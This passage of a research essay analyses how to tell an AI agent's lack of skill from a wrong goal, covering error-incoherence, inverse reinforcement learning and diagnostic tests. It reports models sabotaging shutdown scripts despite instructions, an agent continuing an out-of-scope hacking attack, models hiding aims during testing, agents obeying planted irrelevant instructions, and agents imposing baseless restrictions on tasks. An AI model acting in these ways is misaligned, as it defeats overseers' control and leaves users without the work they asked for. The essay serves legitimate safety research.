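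A less interesting explanation is that the smaller networks stagnated once they could no longer follow the right path, which the paper notes reduced their variance. Stagnating far from the target counts as bias, but it looks like a lack of skill. The sphere-visiting agent that got stuck when Shah and colleagues flipped its view would count as biased for the same reason.

In Sohl-Dickstein's original survey, five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organisations and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, and the raters may have found simple behaviour coherent because it is easy to describe.

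### Averaging several answers

If errors vary, combining several answers should help. The average of E independent answers has the same bias as one answer but only 1/E of the variance:

error of the average = bias² + variance/E

In the two-option example with p = 0.2, a single answer has a bias term of 0.08 and a variance of 0.32. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.08, and averaging 32 cuts it to 0.01. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same.

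The model in the example is right four times in five, so the bias that remains isn't a consistent mistake. If the model took a majority vote among nine answers instead of averaging them, it would be wrong about 2 percent of the time. If it were wrong four times in five, the same vote would be wrong about 98 percent of the time.

Voting therefore helps with only some errors. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tests models on checking mathematical solutions, argues that voting helps a model that has learned the relevant rule but sometimes misapplies it, and reinforces the mistake of a model that consistently applies the wrong rule. Applying the wrong rule is still a lack of skill, even though the errors repeat.

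Agents that act in the world can rarely use this remedy, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, because they usually can't undo their actions and start again.

### Newer models

Studies of newer models have mostly used other measures, and their results are mixed. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their agent tasks five times and scored an agent's consistency on a task as (2q − 1)², where q is its success rate. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency remained low even for recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This score doesn't divide by the error, so it avoids the problem with 1 − p, but a weak model can score well by failing the same tasks every time.

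*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested current systems on much longer tasks. Six systems, including Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, worked as personal assistants for 60 simulated days. They had to notice problems, such as an insurer listing a paid premium as outstanding, and resolve them before a deadline. Each system faced 192 problems in each of three runs. Of all failures, 64.8 percent were on problems that the same system failed in every run. Retrying a failed problem would therefore have succeeded only 18 to 35 percent of the time, depending on how many of the remaining problems a system failed twice rather than once.

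Most errors in *OptionWorld* therefore repeated, which fits poorly with the conclusion that variance dominates on long tasks. The comparison is inexact because five of the systems didn't reason in one unbroken stretch. They started a new conversation each day, carrying over only their notes, monitoring conditions and feedback.

The three most common causes of these failures were information that was missing or not put together, failure to take or adjust an available action, and self-imposed restrictions with no basis in the task. None of these suggests that the system was pursuing another goal. The problems were also usually solvable. Among the five systems that shared a setup, there were 425 cases in which one system failed a problem in all three runs, and in 305 of them another system solved it at least once.

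Graham and colleagues looked for contradictions instead of errors. They asked 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, 175 short questions 20 times each. The questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, had clear answers or high stakes. A language model then sorted each model's answers to a question into incompatible positions. The models averaged the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question, so they rarely contradicted themselves. Most of the models answered with reasoning switched off, so this result doesn't test the link with longer reasoning.

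Other research has found that training models to reason makes their answers more uniform. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), models trained for long reasoning had the smallest variance across repeated samples on MMLU's science and mathematics questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes a model err less often but concentrates the remaining errors. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) finds that wrong answers are more concentrated in reasoning-oriented models. These papers compare different models, while the finding about length compares questions and attempts within one model. The findings could both be true if reasoning models vary less overall but still vary most where they reason longest.

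### Objections and replies

Hard questions could explain the finding about length by causing both long reasoning and unstable answers, so Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question. They split each question's answers at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the group with more reasoning. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they divided attempts by number of actions.

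This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variation. Critics have pointed out that a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one could make a plausible case for any of them, whichever model is answering. A model may also reason for longer on attempts where it is already confused.

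When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets through the developers' settings, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether longer reasoning causes incoherence, and it suggests that long reasoning is probably a warning sign of incoherent errors rather than their cause.

A second dispute concerns what bias means. The critical essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent, and so would a rock. The team accepted this for the broken model but replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until somebody specifies an objective and a way to score the rock against it. That is correct but doesn't help much, because an examiner could simply record the rock's answer to every question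 as "A". All its errors would then repeat, and nobody would conclude that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias further into two parts. The first, objective misspecification, is the gap between what the designers intended and what they trained the model to do. The second is the gap between the training objective and what the model does on average. This second part would include goal misgeneralization, but also any lack of skill that leads to the same mistake each time, so the division still doesn't separate a wrong goal from inability.

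The size of the error matters, as well as how it divides between bias and variance. The same essay gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is about 0.999, and the essay questions why that should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue a harmful goal. The team replied that this would be a much better position, because any goal the model pursued against its training would vary from run to run.

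This reply assumes that the bias and the variance belong to the same behaviour. A model might make many harmless random slips and also have one rare, systematic fault. More slips would raise its error-incoherence without making the fault less dangerous.

The essay also criticizes the paper for ignoring models that hide their aims. The team replied that such a model would be measured as biased, since it would consistently bring about an unwanted result. That is true only in situations where the model acts on its aims. If it behaved well during testing, the test would record only its ordinary mistakes, and its error-incoherence could be high.

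In their conference abstract, Hägele and colleagues wrote that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". The revised abstract says instead that the models' failures become more incoherent, and it replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". The new wording is better because the measure doesn't show how often a model fails or how consistent it is when it succeeds.

### What a repeated failure shows about competence

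A wrong goal, a missing skill and an unused ability can each produce errors that repeat or errors that vary:

| Cause | Errors that repeat | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | A hypothetical agent misses different questions each time to keep its score low |
| Missing skill | KataGo loses to the same ring attack | A model guesses among four options |
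| Unused ability | Claude Haiku 4.5 keeps using a broken search tool until its actions run out | DeepSeek's model spots a conflict in a pension record in all three *OptionWorld* runs but acts on it in only two |

Behavior may also vary for reasons unrelated to failure. Graham and colleagues describe two, ambiguity and indifference. In one experiment they cite, models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The resistance largely disappeared when other researchers made it clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Indifference might explain why Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected, an example that Hägele and colleagues chose for its high variance. In some games, the best strategy is to be unpredictable, as when a poker player bluffs at random.

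A model can also give incompatible answers without having weak skills. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 that were further trained on narrow sets of bad examples. Across 20 answers, a version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. It had also lost 16 percentage points on school mathematics, so general damage to its abilities may partly explain the contradictions. But several other versions lost no mathematical ability and still contradicted themselves more than the original model did.

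Variation is most informative about competence when some attempts succeed. An agent that fixes a software fault in two runs out of five has shown that the fault is fixable and that it can sometimes fix it. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) notes that 22.5 percent of the model-task pairs in Toolathlon, a test of tool use, had mixed outcomes, and takes this to mean that the models could do those tasks but not consistently. That inference is reasonable for long tasks, which an agent is unlikely to complete by luck, but less so for multiple-choice questions. It also depends on how reliable the agent has to be. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, an agent that succeeds in two runs out of five lacks the ability if the task requires more reliability than that.

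Repeated failure doesn't by itself show that a system is unable to do a task. A system that succeeds a fifth of the time will still fail three runs in a row about half the time. The test may also be faulty. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. A competent agent could fail a task with a wrong answer key every time, and more runs would make the failure look more systematic.

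## Why behaviour alone cannot separate skill from goal

When a few failures leave it unclear whether an agent lacked a skill or pursued another goal, watching it in more situations doesn't always settle the question. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that even an observer who knows what an agent would do in every possible situation can't work out what it wants without assuming something about how well it pursues its aims.

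Their result concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour instead of training behaviour on a reward. Economists similarly infer people's preferences from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that both fields assume people are rational, meaning that they choose whatever they expect to serve them best. This is often close enough to the truth to be useful. One project inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. But the assumption is little use for finding out whether an agent is competent, because it presupposes competence.

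### Splitting a policy in two

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent with two parts. The reward R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner p describes how the agent turns its aims into actions, including its skills, false beliefs and habitual mistakes. A perfect planner returns the best policy for any reward R, and a flawed one returns a worse policy. A competence failure is therefore a fault in p, while a wrong goal is a fault in R.

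The observer knows only the policy π, so any planner p and reward R with p(R) = π fit the evidence. The first theorem is that such a planner exists for every policy and every reward. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. So no amount of observed behaviour can rule out any reward.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless because the agent's preferences stay in the same order. Two rewards that express different preferences can also share a best policy in one environment. An observer can tell such rewards apart by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough other environments, but watching more environments doesn't help if the agent's rationality is itself unknown.

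### Three pairs that fit any policy

Suppose a game-playing agent can go left, go right or jump. It goes right when the path is clear and jumps when an enemy is in the way. Let R_π be a reward of 1 for whatever this policy does and 0 for anything else:

| Situation | Left | Right | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path clear | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enemy ahead | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit any policy, including this one:

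1. **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The planner returns "right if clear, jump if there is an enemy" for every reward, so it also returns this when every action is worth 0.
2. **A greedy planner with R_π.** The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. That is right when the path is clear (1 against 0 and 0) and jump when an enemy is ahead.
3. **An anti-greedy planner with −R_π.** The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. With the signs reversed, right is worth −1 on a clear path and the other actions are worth 0, so it goes right. It jumps at enemies for the same reason.

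Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. They explain nothing, since anyone could write them down from the policy alone. Yet each implies a different level of competence. The first agent has no goal and so can't fail, the second never makes a mistake, and the third makes the worst possible choice at every step.

### What a wrong guess could cost

People usually infer a reward in order to act on it, for example by building a machine that helps the agent get what it wants. Regret measures how badly the helper does. It is the difference between the best possible return under the agent's true reward and the return that the helper's policy gets:

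Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards by Everitt, Krakovna and others (2017). Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. One can see why by comparing a reward with its negative:

1. Take the reward R with the widest gap between the returns of the best and worst policies. Call this gap M, which is the largest possible regret.
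2. Suppose the helper's return under R is x below the best. It is then M − x above the worst.
3. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best, so the helper's regret is M − x.
4. Since x and M − x add up to M, at least one of them is M/2 or more.

If there is a single choice between two actions worth 1 and −1, the maximum regret M is 2. A helper that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1, half the maximum, whichever action is the good one. A helper that always picks the same action can have a regret of 2. The bound is for the worst case and doesn't mean that R and −R are equally likely, but if behaviour is the only evidence, it gives no reason to favour either one.

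### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The degenerate pairs look contrived, so it is natural to hope that a preference for simple explanations would exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits the policy yields the policy through one short instruction, "apply p to R". The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
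2. A few more short instructions, such as "pay 1 for whatever π does", turn the policy into each degenerate pair.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

For example, if the simplest pair of planner and reward took 10,000 bits and the extra instructions took 100, no degenerate pair would need more than 10,100. The same reasoning applies to opposite goals, because reversing the sign of any reward and having the planner reverse it back adds very little to the program. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes an agent that wants coins from one that hates them.

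This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the instructions in the first two steps are short. Ordinary programming languages probably qualify, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition. They also assume a finite set of actions, a policy without randomness, and an observer who knows exactly how the environment works. Their most important assumption is that any function from rewards to policies counts as a planner.

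Other measures of simplicity still allow degenerate pairs. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could construct others that divide the complexity more evenly.

The paper proves that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but only conjectures that a sensible account of a person is much more complex. In support, it points out that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple way to extract true preferences from behaviour.

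These points are weaker support than they seem, because human behaviour is complicated too. A sensible account of it could be long and still be the shortest way to generate it. For example, a table of all of a chess program's moves would be astronomically long, whereas the rule "search ahead for a win" is short. The shortest way to write the degenerate pairs would then be to include the true pair, which would make them longer than it. But the difference would be only a few instructions, and writing the pairs in a different language could reverse the order.

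The theorems apply to learned policies as well as to people, because the proofs don't assume the agent is human. It is less clear that the conjecture applies to learned policies, because the evidence for it is about people.

### A policy that always walks right

Consider a simplified version of the CoinRun agent that walks right at every step of every level, wherever the coin is. At least three pairs fit it:

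| Agent | Reward | Planner | Why it misses a coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled right-walker | 1 for each step to the right | Picks the best action | Wrong goal |
| Coin-seeker that can't see coins | 1 for reaching the coin | Picks the best action, but always believes the coin is at the right-hand end | Missing skill |
| Perverse coin-avoider | −1 for reaching the coin | Picks the worst action, with the same false belief | Wrong goal, and it also fails at that goal |

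All three walk to the right whether the coin is on the right, on the left or absent, so testing the policy on another thousand levels would not distinguish them. The coin-avoider is the coin-seeker with both signs reversed, so it fails by its own standard only when it reaches a coin, not when it misses one.

We can reasonably dismiss the coin-avoider explanation because training that rewards coins is very unlikely to produce an agent that hates coins and reliably acts against its own interests. But that reason comes from knowing how the agent was trained, not from observing its behaviour.

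Choosing between the other two is harder, since CoinRun's original training could plausibly produce either. The agents-and-devices measure would give a higher score to walking to the right-hand end as the goal, but only because it already assumes a planner that usually takes the best step towards its goal.

### What an assumption about rationality adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake.

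The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that agents are noisily rational, so that they choose better actions more often:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

Here Q is the expected return from an action, and σ is the amount of noise in the agent's choices. If Q is 1 for going right and 0 for going left, and σ is 1, the agent goes right 73 percent of the time. It would do the same if Q for going right were 2 and σ were 2. An observer who knows neither Q nor σ therefore cannot tell an agent with a weak preference and little noise from one with a strong preference and more noise.

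The formula also treats mistakes as random. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, the method may interpret it as a preference. For example, the method could be used to infer from KataGo's losses to the ring attack that KataGo prefers to have its large groups captured.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore study how far behaviour can depart from a standard model of rationality before the inferred reward is wrong. They argue that no realistic model of people will ever be free of error. Newer methods still rely on similar models. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers an agent's beliefs, desires and goals from its path by assuming that agents take a nearly shortest route to their goal. It notes that strongly irrational routes would break the link between intention and behaviour.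 The method's accuracy can be measured only because the simulator records what each agent actually wanted.

Even an agent known to be competent can be hard to predict. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in a familiar environment and picks the best action. They imagine a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure affects their recovery. The system must then choose for patients who are all taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data. Under one, A would work for 20 percent of these patients and B for 80 percent; under the other, A would work for 80 percent and B for 40 percent. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't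 tell which treatment it will choose.

Uncertainty about the system's goal makes prediction even harder. Bellot and colleagues calculate the lowest value the system could assign to B's advantage over A, on a scale where −1 is the minimum. An observer could rule out A only if this lower bound were above zero. It is −0.4 if the observer knows that the system's goal is for patients to recover. If the system uses its own definition of health, and counts as healthy at least 90 percent of the patients who recover, the bound falls to −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the system's goal relates to recovery, it falls to −1 and the observer can learn nothing about the choice from the data.

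Assumptions about goals are easier to justify for animals than for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can be fairly sure an animal wants food, safety and a mate, which helps us work out what it believes. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, two mice compete for cheese, and one sees its rival walk away from it. The rival may be bluffing, or it may be bad at following a scent. This example illustrates well how hard it is to separate skill from strategy. They also ask how to distinguish the goal of eating cheese from narrower goals, such as eating this particular piece. That question matters less here, because one can often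 decide whether a mouse needs a better sense of smell or a different goal without knowing which piece of cheese it wants.

### What an AI system offers besides its behaviour

A commenter on Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* asked why its two axes, capability and alignment, would be better than a single scale of robustness if Armstrong and Mindermann's result means nobody can split a policy into a planner and a reward. Another replied that the result rules out only a split based on observed behaviour without further assumptions. In practice, people have other information, and can often find out why a system failed by changing the prompt or fine-tuning it.

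If a planning robot's search fails and it stops behind a crate, an observer who assumes it plans perfectly will conclude that its goal was to stand there. The observer could correct this mistake by reading the robot's hand-written reward. A learned policy contains no such reward to read, and it may not pursue the reward used in training.

Fine-tuning also requires an assumption. Suppose developers train the right-walker's network to label images by whether they contain a coin, and the agent then starts fetching coins. This would be good evidence that the agent already had the goal of getting coins but recognised them poorly, provided that the extra training didn't also change its goal. It is plausible that the goal stayed the same if the training never rewarded movement, but the new behaviour alone can't confirm this.

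Another commenter, William_S, proposed a way to measure how much capability a system keeps in an unfamiliar setting, separately from its alignment:

1. Use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward that the system seems to pursue there.
2. Train a fresh system until it does as well on that reward.
3. Count the training steps this takes.

If the fresh system needs a lot of training, the original system must have kept a lot of skill. The proposal sensibly counts skill at an unintended goal, but it relies on an inferred reward, so the ambiguity remains. Suppose the original agent dodges enemies on its way to the right-hand end of the level. A fresh system may need millions of steps to match it if the inferred reward is for getting there alive, but an untrained system matches it immediately if the inferred reward is zero everywhere. An untrained system also matches it immediately under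 the anti-greedy pair, since the original agent then has the lowest possible score. William_S also suggested training the fresh system to copy the original's behaviour, but it is unclear how to tell when the copy is equally competent. The measure would work best for comparing systems whose goal in the new setting is not in dispute.

Another approach is to learn about an agent's planner from tasks where its reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses such tasks to learn how rewards lead to behaviour, and mentions earlier work that estimated drivers' expertise by assuming they did not want to hit obstacles. This works for an AI system if it pursues the known reward on those tasks and makes similar mistakes elsewhere. The CoinRun agent did not pursue the known reward, even on the training levels.

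Researchers can also look inside a system. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and believe from the cards that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, researchers could check whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. But this works only if the variable labelled as its chance of winning actually represents that, and a neural network's internal variables have no labels.

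Arghal and colleagues tried to decode the internal map that a small model, gpt-oss-20b, used as it navigated a grid towards a goal square. They trained a second network to reconstruct this map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. These moves resemble those of the coin-seeker that can't see coins, which has the right goal but a false picture of the world.

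The figure probably overestimates how many failures came from false beliefs. On an open map, two of the four moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would match a blurred map by luck. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real map slightly better than the reconstructed one. When Arghal and colleagues edited the activity from which they had read the map, one layer at a time, the model's moves did not change, so the map may not guide them. Even so, the model's activity can provide evidence for one explanation over another that a record of its moves can't.

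### From a bad outcome to a verdict of misalignment

People investigating an AI incident often lack a full record of behaviour and may know only that something went wrong. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone. An aligned system may cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. If investigators decide what the user intended only after seeing the result, they can describe almost any harm as unintended, and calling the system "misaligned" then means little more than that the outcome was bad.

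Großmann compares this to hindsight in negligence law, where a court should ask what someone could have known when they acted. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, in 2000, the invention would have looked aligned with what people wanted then. If transformers caused great harm decades later, it would be odd to conclude that the system had been misaligned. Großmann therefore recommends setting the standard before looking at the outcome.

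It helps to fix a standard in advance, such as "do not delete files outside this folder". An agent's behaviour can then show that it broke the standard, but not whether it misread the instruction, forgot it or ignored it.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of AI systems apparently working against their users, calls the boundary between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" inherently blurred. Its scoring method tells the classifier to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, which is a cautious example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. According to the paper, ordinary error should become a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models improve. If so, the same action, such as a deletion, could count as a mistake by an older model and as scheming by a newer one, and a rise in recorded scheming could partly reflect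 higher expectations of competence.

A loss of skill can also look like a change of character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests models further trained on bad examples. For behaviours such as sycophancy and deception, it counts any answer that departs from a reference answer as misaligned, so a model that has only forgotten facts, or become worse at resisting a misleading user, would seem less aligned. Larger losses of capability did tend to accompany larger shifts in behaviour. The benchmark flags any model whose capability score has fallen by more than 5 percentage points, and compares each one with a control trained with the same setup but on different answers. If the control loses as much skill without behaving as badly, lost skill probably doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour.

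Sometimes an agent's own words make incompetence an unlikely explanation. Großmann cites METR's investigation of a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so they should continue. That message is hard to reconcile with the agent having misunderstood the limits of the task, which would have been a reasonable first guess from the attack alone.

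## Tests that tell the failures apart

Developers can't tell from a record of behaviour alone whether an agent lacked a skill or pursued another goal. But they can learn a lot by changing one thing and comparing the result with what they would expect under each explanation, provided the change leaves everything else the same.

Tests need to separate four possible explanations for a failure: the agent lacks a skill, has learned a wrong goal, has received a wrong or unclear instruction, or has an ability that it doesn't use. For an agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of the instruction.

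| Test | Missing skill | Wrong learned goal | Wrong or unclear instruction | Unused ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore familiar conditions | Recovers, if it ever had the skill | Appears to recover | No change | Usually no change |
| Make the task easier | Improves | Still pursues the other goal | No change | May improve |
| Move the goal, keep the difficulty | No change | Gets worse | No change | No change |
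| Clarify the instruction | No change | Little change, unless explicit instructions override the goal | Failure disappears | May improve |
| Train a little further | Slow, narrow gains | Quick change of target | Improves, since examples show what is wanted | Quick, broad gains |
| Replay with one fact changed | Improves if the fact was what the agent lacked | Changes if the fact affects the other goal | Improves if the fact settles what is wanted | Little change |
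| Ask separately | Wrong answer | Right answer | Answer depends on the reading | Right answer |
| Read internal states | Needed information is missing or wrong | Plan leads elsewhere | Plan fits another reading | Information is there but the plan ignores it |
| Label the transcript | Right steps, done badly | Competent steps to another end | A different reading of the request | Right step named, then skipped |

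### Restoring familiar conditions

The simplest test is to undo whatever has changed since training. If the agent recovers, the distribution shift triggered the failure, but recovery does not show whether the agent had lost a skill or had a wrong goal. The agent that visits coloured spheres had lost a skill, and it recovers when its view is the right way up. But the CoinRun agent, which had a wrong goal, also gets the coin again when the coin is back by the wall. The test is more useful for detecting a faulty reward, which can cause failure without any shift, as when the boat in CoastRunners went in circles on the same course where it had trained.

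Restoring one feature at a time can show which change caused which failure. Suppose a CoinRun agent gets stuck on levels with altered contrast and a moved coin. If it reaches the end of the level when the contrast is restored, but runs past the coin, the two changes caused different failures.

Outsiders rarely know what a language model trained on, so they usually substitute an ordinary version of the same task. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) adapted 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. They moved a necessary detail from each request to somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a comment in a file. They placed an irrelevant instruction beside it, such as one to create a marker file.

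They measured how often an agent solved the task after seeing the detail, counting only tasks that the same agent could solve from the original request. They also measured how often it ignored the irrelevant instruction. Their score for task alignment is the product of the two:

| Agent | Solved original tasks | Used the detail | Ignored the irrelevant instruction | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
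| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

Across ten agents, ability and task alignment were only weakly linked. GPT-5.5 often did the requested work but also followed the irrelevant instruction, so a lack of skill at the task can't explain its low task alignment score. It may have learned to follow any instruction it reads, or it may be bad at judging which instructions belong to the task, and the scores are consistent with both.

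This test may make weak agents look better than they are. Mavali and colleagues judged whether an agent had followed the irrelevant instruction by what it left behind, such as a new file, so an agent that tried to follow it and failed would count as having ignored it.

### Making the task easier

Arghal and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b mazes in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal square. It succeeded every time. They then removed the door, which made the task easier and the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

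Inability is a poor explanation, since the model could already do the harder version. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The effect was weak, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs. It was clearer when two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of those runs, while an agent with no preference for keys would presumably do so about half the time.

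Designers can also make a task easy from the start. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would protect people at the cost of their own survival. In a typical scenario, an agent has to steer a vehicle into a barrier before it hits a crowd. An agent that runs out of time lets people die, whether it was selfish or just a poor planner. The researchers therefore made sure three or four correct actions were enough for a rescue.

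An easier version of the task can give misleading results if it removes a cue the agent relied on, as it did in Pong. Improvement on the easier version also doesn't prove that the agent lacked a skill, because an agent that tends to save effort will do better when the task requires less of it.

### Moving the goal

To test whether the model had a fixed preference for a particular place or direction, Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed their mazes, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes kept the shortest route the same length, but an agent that had learned to head for one corner would have done much worse in some of the versions. They found no statistically significant difference in the model's performance, so its mistakes probably didn't come from such a preference.

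Mazes that are equally hard for a route-planning program may not be equally hard for a neural network, as the sphere agent's trouble with a flipped view shows. So a drop in performance after such a change could reflect lost skill.

Where the agent goes instead of the intended goal is a useful clue, but it can mislead. For example, a robot arm may reach for an object's old position only because it has memorised the movement.

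### Clarifying the instruction

Researchers at Google DeepMind used this test on apparent resistance to shutdown. In an experiment by Palisade Research, models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. Some interfered with the shutdown. The DeepMind researchers built a similar environment and varied what Gemini 2.5 Pro was told, with 1,000 runs of each version:

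| Instructions about shutdown | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| None in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

The measure counted even a pause to save answers against the model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the clarified instructions. All three models complied every time when the request to shut down came after they had finished the problems. The researchers concluded that the models had received two conflicting instructions without a clear order of priority.

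Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report a less clear-cut result from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The clarity and strength of the instruction affected behaviour, but some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials even when explicitly told not to. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

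The two results are compatible, because an instruction can forbid interference without saying what should happen to the unfinished task. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified wording in their environment, it worked less well than theirs. Still, a model that disregards a plain prohibition 97 times in 100 has probably not misunderstood it. It seems more likely that the model has learned to put finishing the task first.

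Another possibility is that some models treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. Gemini considered whether it was in 33 percent of the runs where it didn't comply, and in 89 percent of the few runs where it didn't comply despite being told in advance to allow shutdown.

Critics of the DeepMind study objected that clear instructions may only hide an unwanted tendency. Current models weigh explicit instructions heavily, so an instruction that names the behaviour can suppress it without removing its cause. The objection is fair, but researchers could partly address it by stating a general priority, such as respecting the user's intentions, and checking whether several related problems disappear together.

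Sometimes the right response to an unclear instruction is to ask. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how short a quick stop is. Four models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the missing information at the start. When they had to get it by asking a simulated colleague, they solved 4 to 24 percent. GPT-5.5, tested later, solved 29 percent.

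The models could evidently do the programming, and the gaps in the instructions were part of the problem. But the models often guessed when they could have asked a colleague. Trinh and colleagues describe this as a failure of judgment, not capability. Knowing when to ask is also a skill, however, so this may still be a competence failure outside programming.

### Training a little further

Trinh and colleagues then tested whether training would help. They trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, the model received a further reward based on the share of gaps it had asked about. It learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its results on programming tasks, and vice versa.

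Practice with databases can't have taught the model the missing details of a programming task, so it must have changed something more general. The model may already have been able to notice missing details and become more inclined to use that ability. It is less likely that the model only learned to ask more often, because the share of its questions that were useful also rose on new tasks of the kind it had trained on. But 120 tasks are enough practice that the model could have learned to notice missing details during training.

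Further training can also make up for an unclear instruction, since the examples or rewards show the model what the developers meant, so developers should clarify the instruction before training. They should also train a copy, because they want to explain the original model's failure.

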